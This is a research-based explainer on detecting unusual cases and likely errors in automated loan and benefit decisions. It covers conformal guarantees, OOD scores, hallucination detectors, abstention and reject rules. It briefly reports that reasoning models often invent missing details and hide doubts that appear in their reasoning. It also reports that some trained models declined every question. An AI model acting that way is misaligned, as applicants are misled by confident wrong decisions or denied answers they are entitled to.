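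The p-value comes with a guarantee if ordinary applicants are *exchangeable* with the calibration cases. *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (2024) defines cases as exchangeable if reordering them does not change their joint probability distribution. A new ordinary applicant is then equally likely to have the highest of the 1,000 scores, the second highest, and so on. The chance of being in the top ten is 1%, so the lender flags 1% of ordinary applicants. The guarantee holds for any distribution of applicants and any way of computing the score.

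The guarantee is an upper limit, and the actual false-alarm rate can be slightly lower. For continuous scores, *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) gives a lower limit of ⌊β(n + 1)⌋ / (n + 1), where β is the threshold, n is the number of calibration cases, and the brackets mean rounding down. With 250 calibration cases and a threshold of 1%, the rate is between 0.8% (2/251) and 1%. With fewer than 99 cases, no applicant can get a p-value as low as 0.01, so the lender would never flag anyone.

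The guarantee also holds only on average over possible sets of calibration cases. A lender has just one set, which may produce a higher false-alarm rate than intended. With 999 cases and a threshold of 1%, the lender's true false-alarm rate has a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. With 99 cases and the same threshold, the rate is above 2% for about 14% of lenders. Bates and colleagues provide adjusted p-values that control the false-alarm rate for at least a chosen share of users, such as 90%, but these can make the detector less sensitive.

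Exchangeability does not guarantee that the lender catches any OOD cases, because detection depends on how well the score behind the conformal p-value separates them from ordinary applicants. If the score were a random number, the lender would still flag exactly 1% of ordinary applicants, as guaranteed, but it would also flag only 1% of OOD applicants.

It also defines a false alarm differently from how a lender would. If Halina is rare but comes from the same source as the calibration cases, flagging her counts as a false alarm, even though her score may be badly wrong. So the 1% of ordinary applicants whom the lender flags probably include many of the rare people it most wants to review.

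A detector's false-alarm rate can differ from the set rate for part of a population. In *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse*, Ali (2026) set five detectors to a false-alarm rate of 5% on census-income data. Among real people with a favourable outcome, the detectors flagged between 4.4% and 7.9%. This is probably because the guarantee covers a random person from the whole population, and people with favourable outcomes are not a random sample. Combining detectors can also raise the rate. A lender that reviews everyone flagged by at least one of three detectors, each set to 5%, could review up to 15% of ordinary applicants.

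### Whether the scores answer the right question

Researchers have proposed many improvements to these scores, especially for image classifiers. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that most of these methods cannot work reliably because they depend on a classifier that never learned what distinguishes ordinary cases from OOD ones.

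A neural network converts its input into intermediate numbers, called *features*, before it produces an answer. Some out-of-distribution (OOD) scores measure how far these features are from those of the training cases, for instance with Mahalanobis distance. Others measure how uncertain the network is about which of the known answers to give. Li and colleagues point out that neither kind of score measures whether the case comes from a different distribution than the training cases.

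In one experiment, a network that recognised airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy was shown dogs. Telling cats from airplanes and trucks doesn't require the details that distinguish cats from dogs, so the network's features for the two animals overlapped almost entirely. The Mahalanobis distance of these features detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

Similarly, a credit model may have learned to ignore previous credit in another country if this information didn't help to predict default among the lender's past customers. An applicant whose whole credit history is abroad could then have the same features as a customer who has never borrowed.

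Uncertainty can also be high for ordinary cases, because some of them are ambiguous. Some photos in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, show several objects, so more than one label is correct, and networks are rightly uncertain about them. When Li and colleagues compared these photos with real OOD images, uncertainty distinguished the two with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

Li and colleagues also tested how much a better distance measure could help. For four networks trained on ImageNet, they built an "oracle", a linear classifier that learned from the features of both ordinary and OOD images. No real detector has this advantage, because nobody knows in advance which OOD cases will arrive. On the harder sets of images, even the oracle could not fully separate the two groups. They call the remaining error irreducible. This is slightly too strong, because a more flexible classifier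 might find differences that a linear one misses, but the result does suggest that the features lack some of the necessary information.

Much of the other error came from irrelevant features. When the researchers used their knowledge of the OOD images to keep only the most useful combinations of features, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best selection for one kind of OOD image made the detector worse on other kinds. A lender has the same problem, since the attributes that would reveal a new kind of fraud may be useless for detecting applicants like Halina.

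### Why the usual remedies fall short

Larger networks trained on more data learn more detailed features, so detection improves with scale, but slowly. Even with the largest model that Li and colleagues tested, which was trained on internet-scale data, the oracle had an error of more than 5% on the hardest comparison. The best practical detector did worse than the oracle at every model size.

Ensembles measure uncertainty about which model is right. As a lender collects more ordinary cases, its models' predictions should differ less, and with unlimited data this uncertainty disappears. Out-of-distribution (OOD) applicants would still exist, but the models' predictions for them would no longer differ. In a test with images of airplanes, dogs and trucks, an approximate measure of this uncertainty became worse at OOD detection as the training data grew.

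*Generative models* estimate p(x), the density of a profile among ordinary cases. This seems more promising, but whether a case is OOD depends on the ratio p(x|OOD) / p(x), where p(x|OOD) is the profile's density among OOD cases. A rare profile is therefore suspicious only if it is relatively more common among OOD cases.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a single attribute that averages 0 for ordinary cases and 2 for OOD cases, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. A generative model that describes the ordinary cases perfectly gives −2 and +2 the same density, so both count as equally suspicious, although only +2 is typical of OOD cases. Its AUROC is about 0.86. A model that wrongly places the ordinary average far below zero is a better detector, with an AUROC approaching 0.92, because higher values always count as more suspicious.

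Density also depends on the scale used to measure income. If a lender has as many customers earning between 200,000 and 220,000 as between 20,000 and 22,000, the density per unit of currency is ten times lower in the higher range, because that range is ten times as wide. If the lender uses the logarithm of income, as many do, both ranges have the same width and the same density, so the higher earners no longer look unusual.

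A lender could instead train a classifier with an extra category for "none of the above". This works if future OOD cases resemble the examples in that category. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples for the extra category. The network recognised bottles and cans as OOD because they resemble cups, but had trouble with hamsters and mice.

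These results come mainly from images. Part of the criticism doesn't apply to a lender that computes distances directly from the application form, because those distances include every recorded attribute, whether or not it helps to predict default. Irrelevant attributes are still a problem, though, and no score can use information that the form leaves out.

### Predicting errors instead of origins

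The best reply to Li and colleagues is that a lender only needs to know whether its prediction about Halina is likely to be wrong. A score might predict such errors even if it can't show whether a case comes from a different distribution.

Ulmer and colleagues' medical results show how different these goals are. The two collections of intensive-care records barely overlapped, so patients from one were clearly OOD for a model trained on the other. Yet the models predicted deaths well in both, so sending all of the new patients to a human reviewer would have achieved little. The detectors did not identify emergency admissions as unusual, but the models' AUROC for predicting deaths among them was only 0.71 to 0.74, against about 0.85 for most models on the general test patients.

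Evidence from images suggests that a model's confidence helps predict its errors. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared many scores in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* and found that simple scores based on the model's probabilities best predicted which ordinary images it would misclassify. The best score for detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) images varied with the type of network and with how much those images differed from the ordinary ones.

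An office can use both kinds of score. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) accept a prediction only if two scores each pass their own threshold, one indicating that the case is ordinary and the other that the prediction is right. In their image tests, the OOD score helped a lot when the new images were very different from the training images, but little when they were similar. They also cite earlier studies in which better OOD detection did not necessarily lead to better detection of errors.

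This reply is weaker for credit than for images. A clear photo of a cat has a definite answer, but a borrower with a 45% risk of default may or may not repay. Even a perfect model will be wrong for 45% of such borrowers if it predicts that they will repay. Low confidence predicts errors partly because some people's outcomes are hard to predict, and a reviewer with the same information can't do much about that. The confidence score may not reveal that the model has learned too little about someone. If Halina's true risk is 4% and the model estimates 12%, its maximum softmax probability is 0.88, which looks fairly confident.

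### Results on tables

Several large tests from 2026 use tables, the kind of data that lenders and benefit offices have. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez removed one class at a time from public datasets, trained on the remaining classes, and checked whether each score detected cases from the missing class. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, held out the smallest suitable class in each of 14 tables and took all test cases from people, groups or periods that were not in the training data.

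| Score | AUROC in Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez | New-class cases rejected in the same study | AUROC in Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.774 | 31% | 0.742 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.744 | 31% | 0.712 |
| Isolation forest | 0.703 | 25% | 0.705 |
| Model's own confidence | 0.542 | 4% | 0.566 |

The rejection rates are for a threshold that accepts 95% of cases from known classes. Even the two distances miss more than two thirds of the new cases at that threshold. The model's confidence rejects 4% of new cases and 5% of ordinary ones, so it is useless there. (For this score, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez used entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread, and Wu and colleagues used the maximum softmax probability.)

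Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez's own classifier did about as well as nearest-neighbour distance, with an AUROC of 0.777, and rejected 36% of the new cases. It is a decision tree that also records what is normal for the attributes each branch does not use, so it can identify which attributes made a case unusual. That would help a reviewer more than a score alone.

Testing a score on a new class is an imperfect way to find out whether it can detect an unusual applicant. Ulmer and colleagues chose unfamiliar patient groups for their tests because, when a model predicts one of two outcomes, a third is very unlikely to occur. The same is true of a credit model, since Halina will either repay or default. A score that detects a new class may miss a rare combination of attributes, and results also vary a lot between datasets.

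*MacrOData* (Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 detectors in a much larger test, on 2,446 tables. Some tables contained real anomalies such as fraud and equipment faults, some used cases from other classes as anomalies, and the rest were artificial. OutFormer, a neural network pretrained to detect outliers in tables, had the best average rank, 4.8 out of 14. EGMM, an ensemble method, ranked almost as high at 4.9. Nearest-neighbour distance averaged 6.7, and isolation forest was among the weaker methods at 9.6.

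Nearest-neighbour distance had looked better on ADBench, the previous standard test, which has only 57 datasets. Ding and colleagues attribute that result to the kind of outlier ADBench contains. Most seem to be unusual on many attributes at once, like records with random noise added throughout. A distance over all attributes detects such cases easily, but Halina is unusual in a subtler way.

Some of the artificial tables in MacrOData contain *dependence outliers*, which are much closer to Halina's situation. The researchers can create one by taking an ordinary case and reversing the rank of some attributes, so that a value higher than 93% of the others becomes lower than 93% of them. If the attributes are normally distributed, this turns the profile (+1.5, +1.5) into Halina's (+1.5, −1.5). The overall ranking of detectors also covers many other kinds of outliers, so the best detector overall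 may not be the best for her.

OutFormer's lead also depends on the test. Four of MacrOData's five authors also developed OutFormer. In Wu and colleagues' tests, OutFormer's AUROC was 0.682, below all three simpler methods at the top of the table above. A lender would be wise to start with nearest-neighbour distance and compare any more complicated method with it on the lender's own data.

### When a new source looks like a new kind of case

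OutFormer may have scored lower because Wu and colleagues' tests include new *entities*, their term for people, groups and periods. On an online marketplace, for example, the entity is the seller and the class is the type of product. A detector should flag a type of product that the model has never seen, but it should accept a familiar type from a new seller.

Tabular foundation models make predictions from past cases supplied as context. On one table of gesture data, one such model, TabPFN, had a median confidence of 0.98 for known classes from familiar entities, 0.51 for known classes from new entities, and 0.76 for an unknown class. An office that treated low confidence as a warning sign would therefore flag the harmless new entities before the unknown class. Other detectors had the same tendency, with 13 out of 14 rating new entities as more unusual than familiar ones when the context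 stayed the same.

Wu and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of how such a network predicts. The model gives each past case a weight, which is smaller the further that case is from the new one, and combines the weighted cases with a starting assumption. Suppose the starting assumption is a 50% chance of repayment, with a weight of 1. If the past cases have a total weight of 20, of which 19 belongs to people who repaid, the predicted chance of repayment is (0.5 + 19) / 21, or 93%. If the applicant is so far from every past case that the total weight is only 0.1, of which 0.095 belongs to people who repaid, the prediction is (0.5 + 0.095) / 1.1, or 54%. People who repaid hold 95% of the past cases' weight in both examples, so the model is less confident in the second only because the applicant is unfamiliar.

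A ReLU network behaves in the opposite way, and real tabular models don't always follow the simple pattern either. On three of the 14 tables, cases further from the context got higher confidence, and the maximum softmax probability detected unknown classes far worse than guessing.

Random test splits hide the problem because they usually put cases from the same entity in both the context and the test data. In tests of eight detectors on six tables, this raised every detector's AUROC, by 5 to 16 percentage points, and changed which ones scored highest. For a lender, the entity could be an employer, a broker or a month of applications. A detector may do well in tests on customers of existing brokers, then flag many ordinary people when a new broker joins. Conformal p-values don't prevent this, because applicants from the new broker are not exchangeable with calibration cases from the old ones.

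Wu and colleagues' own method, CCD, estimates what ordinary cases from new entities look like. It removes one group of entities at a time from the context, scores their cases using the rest, and compares future applicants against these scores. CCD combines three distances with the model's confidence, giving less weight to distances that new entities strongly affect. Its average AUROC was 0.818, the best of the 17 detectors, but on its worst table it was 0.488, no better than guessing. CCD requires records that identify the entities. It also assumes that new entities will resemble existing ones, which would not hold for a broker who brings in a completely different kind of customer.

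## Detecting that a language model may be wrong about a case

Scores such as Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distance compare an applicant with the training cases. A lender has those cases for its own scoring model, but not for a language model it rents from another company. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* that developers often keep their training text secret, and that averaging over all of it would take too much computation anyway. A small sample is a poor substitute because it may not represent such varied text.

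Distance would also be a poor measure of how unusual an applicant is. Halina's file might read, "The applicant is 58, has a job and a small business, and lives with her son, a student." The wording is ordinary, so the text looks typical even though the combination of circumstances is rare. A typical applicant's file could look strange just because the scan was poor. Most methods for language models therefore look for signs that the answer is wrong, whether or not the case is unusual.

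### Token probabilities and stated confidence

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token before it picks one. *Perplexity* summarises the probabilities of the tokens it picked, as the exponential of their average negative logarithm. If an answer's three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.36 and the perplexity is 0.36^(−1/3), or 1.41. A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every token it picked a probability of 1, and higher values mean more uncertainty.

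Some of this uncertainty is only about wording. "Halina qualifies" and "She is eligible" mean the same thing, but the model divides probability between them. In a long answer, each of the few tokens that state the decision also counts no more than any of the hundreds of others. An office could look only at the probability of the final "yes" or "no", but after a page of faulty reasoning towards "no", the model will probably give "no" a high probability.

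Many commercial models don't reveal their full probabilities. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests computing them with a separate open-weight model, whose parameters are public. The result reflects the uncertainty of that second model, which may have learned different facts.

An office can also ask the model how confident it is. In a method called P(True), the office asks the model in a second prompt whether its own answer is true, and uses the probability of "true" as the score. When Liu and colleagues tested this on three sets of questions, the AUROC was 0.39 to 0.51 for Llama-3.2-3B, which is about as good as guessing or worse, and 0.68 to 0.73 for Qwen-2.5-7B. Both are small, older models, so an office would have to test the method on the model it uses.

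### Repeated sampling and semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) address the wording problem in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Their method asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness, and measures how much the answers differ in meaning. *HalluScan* (2026) describes the steps. Software puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, and calculates the share of answers in each group, p₁, p₂ and so on. The *semantic entropy* is then

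H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Suppose Halina qualifies for a loan in seven of ten answers and doesn't in the other three. The entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or 0.61 nats (the unit of entropy when it is calculated with natural logarithms). An even split gives 0.69, the maximum for two groups, and ten answers that all differ in meaning give 2.30. Ten identical answers give 0, even if they are wrong.

Semantic entropy detects only what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. *Semantic Energy* (2025) notes that language models tend to repeat the same wrong answer, which semantic entropy then rates as reliable. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), Llama-3-8B produced the same output all ten times for about 12% of its hallucinations on a reading test.

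The problem may be worse for exception chains, since Claude Opus 4.6 was wrong in all 70 trials of the seven spacecraft cases it failed. Even if a model gives the wrong answer only 95% of the time, ten samples will all be wrong in about 60% of attempts (0.95¹⁰).

An office can learn more from the samples by comparing the reasons as well as the results. Suppose all ten answers approve Halina, but six rely on exception B, for salaried applicants, and four on exception D, for people who have repaid an earlier loan. The entropy is 0 for the results but 0.67 for the reasons. B doesn't apply to Halina because she is also self-employed, and comparing only the results would miss this mistake.

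### Probes on internal activations

Each layer of a language model produces *activations*, which are intermediate numbers like the features of an image classifier. A *probe* is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict whether the model's answer is wrong. To train one, an office needs a set of cases with known results, the model's answers to them, and the activations behind each answer.

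*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research from 2023 in which simple probes predicted whether statements were true more accurately than the probability of the text did. Other probes estimate semantic entropy from the model's activations, without having to generate many answers.

A probe may pick up a problem that the answer doesn't mention. According to *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), the internal states of reasoning models distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones, but the models often fail to say that a problem is unsolvable. An office can only use a probe if it has access to the model's activations, which providers of commercial models generally don't offer. Liu and colleagues also note that trained detectors can be sensitive to distribution shift. An office's past files include few applicants like Halina, so a probe trained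 on those files may be least reliable for unusual applicants, for whom the office needs it most.

### Distance to the office's own cases

An office can't measure the distance to a language model's training text, but it can measure the distance to its own past cases. Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, uses a small network to compress a language model's activations for each case into a shorter list of numbers. The method then combines three quantities:

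- Similarity, q, is the number of nearest past cases, counted outwards from the new one, that the model got right and that have the same predicted result. The count stops at the first past case that fails either test.
- Distance, d, is close to 1 if the new case is very near a past case, and 0 if it is further away than any case in a separate labelled set.
- Magnitude, z, is the small network's raw output for each possible result.

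The confidence in result i is (2 + q)^(d × zᵢ), divided by the sum of the same expression over all possible results.

Suppose the raw outputs for Halina are 2 for approval and 0 for refusal. An ordinary softmax would give approval a probability of 88%. With q = 98 and d = 0.9, Schmaltz's formula gives over 99.9%. With q = 0 and d = 0.1, it gives 53%, and with d = 0 it always gives 50%. The same raw outputs can thus give a probability anywhere from 50% to nearly 100%, depending on how well the model did on similar cases.

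Schmaltz trained the method to classify film reviews as positive or negative and then tested it on social media posts. The ordinary confidence of the language model Phi-3.5 reached the 95% threshold for acceptance on about 96% of the posts, but only 78% of those answers were right. The strictest version of Schmaltz's method accepted under 2% of the posts and classified all of those correctly. On ordinary film reviews, it accepted about 68% and was right on 99% of those.

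The method is very safe, but it rejects a lot of posts that Phi-3.5 would have classified correctly. If a new kind of report changed the style of an office's files, the method might send nearly everything to staff.

### Hallucination detection as OOD detection

Liu and colleagues adapt detectors built for image classifiers to language models, since choosing the next token is also a classification, with every token in the vocabulary as a possible class. One of their scores, fDBD, measures how far the activations behind a token are from the point where the model would choose a different token. A short distance suggests uncertainty. An answer's score is the average over its tokens.

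The original detector uses the average activations over the training data, which outsiders can't compute for a language model. Liu and colleagues replace this average with the point where the model's preferences among tokens differ least, which they can calculate from the model's parameters. Here are their AUROCs for detecting wrong answers:

| Model and type of question | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | fDBD |
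|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, common sense | 0.632 | 0.606 | 0.692 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, maths word problems | 0.696 | 0.644 | 0.764 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, algebra | 0.729 | 0.647 | 0.762 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, common sense | 0.619 | 0.591 | 0.725 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, maths word problems | 0.715 | 0.668 | 0.772 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, algebra | 0.717 | 0.696 | 0.782 |

The new score is better than perplexity in every row and adds only about 2% to the running time. The comparison is a bit unfair to semantic entropy, which had only three samples per question. Liu and colleagues note that their scores can lose their advantage when answers are only a few tokens long, which could be a problem for an office that asks only for "eligible" or "ineligible".

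The connection with OOD detection is also looser than the paper's title suggests. Liu and colleagues count every wrong answer as a hallucination and test whether the scores detect wrong answers to fairly standard questions, not whether they detect questions from a different distribution. An AUROC of 0.77 on maths problems therefore gives little indication of how well fDBD would work on someone like Halina.

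### Why no detector works everywhere

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai et al., 2026) compared several families of detectors on Llama-3.1-8B and found that none was best on every test. The paper's own detector removes influential words from a question and measures how the balance between two candidate answers changes. It had the highest AUROC on trivia questions, at 0.949, but scored 0.747 on maths word problems, where a detector based on activations reached 0.806. MiniCheck, which compares answers with reference material, scored 0.987 on questions about scientists when given their full profiles, and 0.506 on the maths problems. Semantic entropy ranged from 0.503 to 0.752.

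Removing words from a case description could help detect a misread exception chain. If a model wrongly lets the self-employment rule cancel exception D, it will refuse Halina. With the mention of self-employment removed, the same model should approve her under exception B. She passes under the lender's policy either way, so a change in the result would reveal the error.

Tong and colleagues attribute the differences to the type of error. A model that has learned a false fact will repeat it confidently, so only outside evidence exposes the mistake. When a model lacks the fact or its reasoning is unstable, its answers tend to vary, so repeated sampling can help. When a misleading word in the question causes the error, removing that word is the most direct test.

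Tong and colleagues report results that fit this explanation only partly. They attribute 48% of the errors on trivia questions to false knowledge and 11% to misleading context. This should favour MiniCheck, but removing words worked much better. They also assigned the error types after the fact, so an office couldn't use them to choose a detector for a new case. *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a survey by Alansari and Luqman (2025), concludes that combining several methods is the most promising approach.

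### Whether models decline to answer

A language model can also flag a doubtful case itself by declining to decide it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. Some rested on a false premise, and others had answers that changed after the models' training. The questions most like an incomplete application left out necessary details. Some, for example, were maths problems with everything deleted except the final question.

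Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less, on average, than the same models without it. They often made up missing details. Sometimes doubts appeared in the written reasoning but not in the final answer. Longer reasoning made answers more accurate but generally did not increase abstention, and sometimes reduced it. Instructions that described when to abstain helped both kinds of model.

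These models are now old, but several later studies suggest the same. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested seven reasoning models and found a wider gap between answering and abstaining than in their counterparts without reasoning training. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which used instructions for robots, GPT-5.4 abstained less often at a higher reasoning setting.

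Models have improved a lot at declining questions about facts they can't recall. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced a test of difficult factual questions, the best models gave only slightly more right answers than wrong ones. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), which has harder questions, Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54 on a scale where 0 means as many right answers as wrong ones and 100 is perfect. Gemini 4 Argon gives a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions it doesn't get right, and a partial answer or none to the rest. If it got 60 of 100 questions right, it would answer one or two of the other 40 wrongly. But the test has no case files, so it doesn't measure whether a model notices when a file lacks information.

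A clear option to abstain helps with missing data, but not enough. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) gave models scientific questions after removing the data needed to answer them. When the answer choices included "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer", Claude Opus 5.5 chose it 59% of the time, and it never did so when the data was complete.

Training can make a much bigger difference. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and c points, between 0 and 1, for declining to answer. Here c works like the confidence target that Kalai and colleagues propose for tests. On problems from a mathematics competition, the most cautious setting (c = 0.8) reduced wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% and correct ones by only 3.1 percentage points. The model must have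 declined at least 73% of the problems. In some experiments, standard training methods with the same rewards produced models that always declined.

### Checks on the case before any answer

An office can also examine the case itself before a language model answers. If the office has coded its policy for a rule engine, the engine can prove that the case lacks a fact the coded rules require, that none of these rules covers the case, or that two of them give opposite results. The engine can also determine that several exceptions apply or that a rule changed after the model's training, but these findings only suggest that the model is more likely to err.

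The engine tries every possible value of a missing fact to find out whether it is required. Suppose Halina's file does not record whether she has repaid a loan from this lender. If she has, she passes under exception D. If she hasn't, she fails, because her self-employment rules out exception B, so the lender has to ask her. But if the file records the repaid loan and omits her self-employment, she passes either way. A check for empty fields would hold up her application in both cases.

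The lender's chain has no gaps, because anyone who doesn't pass fails automatically. Suppose it instead had one rule to approve people with three years of records and another to refuse people with neither three years of records nor a salaried job. Halina has a salaried job but only two years of records, so neither rule applies to her. The engine can prove this unless the programmers have added an automatic refusal for everyone else, which would hide the gap.

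Suppose another page of the policy requires three years of records from everyone over 55, without exception. Halina fails under this rule but passes under exception D. The engine can report the conflict unless the code applies whichever rule comes first. Running every combination of conditions in advance, which finds coding errors, also reveals such gaps and conflicts.

Halina also triggers exceptions B and D and the rule that cancels B. The engine can count these reliably, but the count doesn't prove that a language model will get her case wrong. GPT-5.4, for example, made no errors on the spacecraft cases.

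A date check compares the date each rule last changed with the date the language model's training data ends. If the training data ends before July 2025, for example, the model may still apply the old upper age for the SNAP time limit. A later end date reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because much of the training text may still give the old age. The obvious remedy is to give the model the current rule. Relying on the model to abstain would be risky, since Kirichenko and colleagues found that models with more accurate answers tended to abstain less on questions whose answers had changed.

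### Tests on rule-based decisions

The AUROC figures for semantic entropy, probes and fDBD come from question-answering tests, and Schmaltz used film reviews, social media posts and true-or-false statements. None of these studies used applications for loans, benefits or insurance. The Korean insurance study, which measured how often models abstain when a fact is missing, comes closest to a real eligibility decision.

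In *Solving versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) tested a separate check for problems in a file. They used 91 short descriptions of US taxpayers and made 78 versions with a necessary number missing and 108 with contradictory facts, such as a couple who file both jointly and separately. Six models received the law and had to return either the tax owed or no answer.

When a number was missing, the models declined to answer in 27% to 92% of cases. When the facts contradicted each other, the four models that did best on complete files declined in at most 15% of cases, and in 63% to 76% they returned the same tax as for the original file. But these models flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions when a separate prompt asked them only to check whether the facts were sufficient and consistent.

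Sadowski and Chudziak then withheld the answer whenever this check flagged a contradiction. Across all six models, this raised abstention on contradictory files to between 71% and 83% and reduced accuracy on the original files by at most 5.1 percentage points. For the four strongest models, looking for disagreement among three runs detected only 11% to 35% of the contradictions. Repeated sampling can probably detect more than this, because most of the models ran with settings that make their answers vary little.

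The same check was useless for finding missing facts. It reported something missing in 95% to 100% of the files with a number removed, but also in 80% of the original files. The descriptions often left out details that a strict reader might want, such as whether the taxpayer was blind. An office would need to specify which facts each decision requires, or use a rule engine to determine them.

An office should run a contradiction check on the original file, before anyone turns it into structured data. A form with one field for filing status can hold only "jointly" or "separately", so the conflict disappears when someone fills in the form. The check is less reliable when the contradiction depends on a legal definition. The four strongest models flagged 95% to 97% of conflicts about filing status, but only 30% to 59% of those about dependants. Some of the conflicts about dependants may not be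 real, because a file could correctly record that Halina lives with her son and has no dependants if the son doesn't meet the legal definition of one.

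## Choosing which applications to hold back

An office with a good detector still has to choose which applications to hold for a person. Holding every doubtful case catches more of the system's mistakes but overloads the staff and keeps applicants waiting. The standard solution is to weigh the burden of a review against the harm of a mistake. To do this, the office must know how likely each decision is to be wrong, which is hardest to estimate for unusual applicants.

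### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong decision costs 1, a correct one costs 0, and a review costs d, all in the same unit. If the system has a probability e of being wrong about an applicant, letting it decide costs e on average. The office should therefore hold the application for review when e is greater than d. This is *Chow's rule*, which C. K. Chow published in 1970.

If a review costs a tenth as much as a mistake, the office holds every application with more than a 10% chance of error. When there are only two possible outcomes, it holds applications whose probability of repayment is between 10% and 90%. The office doesn't need the exact probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which a review costs a fifth as much as a mistake, so it is enough to know that the probability is above 80%, whether it is 88% or 96%. With two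 outcomes, the chance of error is never above 50% if the system predicts the more likely one, so the rule holds no applications when a review costs at least half as much as a mistake.

The cost d has to include the reviewers' mistakes. If a review takes staff time worth 0.05 and reviewers get 8% of these cases wrong, d is 0.13. Reviewers may also struggle with the same cases as the model, in which case a review achieves little.

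The harm of a wrongly refused asylum claim and an hour of an official's time are hard to measure in the same unit. An office can instead set a maximum error rate for the system's own decisions and hold as few cases as possible, or fix the share of cases the system must decide and minimize the error rate among them. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that both approaches lead to the same kind of policy as Chow's rule, in which the office ranks applications by the expected harm from letting the system decide them and holds those above a cutoff. An office with enough staff to review 8% of applications would hold the top 8%.

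### When the two mistakes have different costs

A lender usually loses more from a wrong approval than from a wrong refusal. Suppose a wrong approval costs it 5,000, a wrong refusal 1,000 and a review 300. If an applicant's probability of default is p, approval costs 5,000 × p on average and refusal costs 1,000 × (1 − p). Approval is cheaper than a review when p is below 6%, and refusal is cheaper than a review when p is above 70%. The lender holds the applications in between for review. In general, if a wrong approval costs A, a wrong refusal R and a review d, the cutoffs are d/A and 1 − d/R.

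The model gives Halina a 12% probability of default, so the lender holds her application. The lender would have approved her immediately if the model had given the correct figure of 4%.

The cutoffs depend heavily on whose costs the lender counts. A wrong refusal might cost the lender only 250 in lost profit, even if the applicant loses a house purchase. A review costs 300, so a lender that counts only its own costs would never review anyone. It would refuse every applicant with a risk above about 5%, including Halina.

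Tortorella (2000), in *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers*, derived the two cutoffs from a classifier's results on past cases, so the rule does not need accurate probabilities. Tortorella tested it on a diabetes dataset with seven sets of costs, in all of which a review cost 12.5 units. Holding patients back was worthwhile in only three sets, where a missed case of diabetes cost at least 100 units and a false alarm at least 50. With the highest costs, 400 and 200, the rule held back 70% of the patients with diabetes and 57% of the others. These percentages are rough because the test set had only about 77 people. The formula also leaves out the benefit of a correct diagnosis that results from the review, which makes holding patients back look less useful than it is.

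### Risk and coverage

*Coverage* is the share of applications that the system decides itself, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those decisions. A *risk-coverage curve* plots selective risk against coverage as the office changes its cutoff.

Suppose a system would get 60 of 1,000 applications wrong. At full coverage, the risk is 6%. If the office holds back the 200 least confident decisions and 36 of them are wrong, 24 errors remain among 800 decisions, so the risk is 3% at 80% coverage. If it holds back another 300 and 14 of those are wrong, the risk falls to 2% at 50% coverage. The extra 300 reviews prevent far fewer mistakes than the first 200. If the confidence score were useless, the risk would stay at about 6% however many applications the office held back.

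Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, which Franc and colleagues interpret as the average risk when the coverage is picked at random. An office operates at one point on the curve, so it should compare systems at the coverage it plans to use. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) splits the gap between a real curve and an ideal one into five parts, including noise in the outcomes, the limits of the model and errors in the ranking. A better confidence score can fix the ranking but can't reduce the noise in outcomes such as whether a borrower repays.

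### When the confidence is wrong

Chow's rule requires the true chance of error, but the office only has an estimate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate cutoff for each predicted class. Separate cutoffs can help if the model is overconfident about refusals but not about approvals, though not if it is overconfident only about the few unusual people among those it approves.

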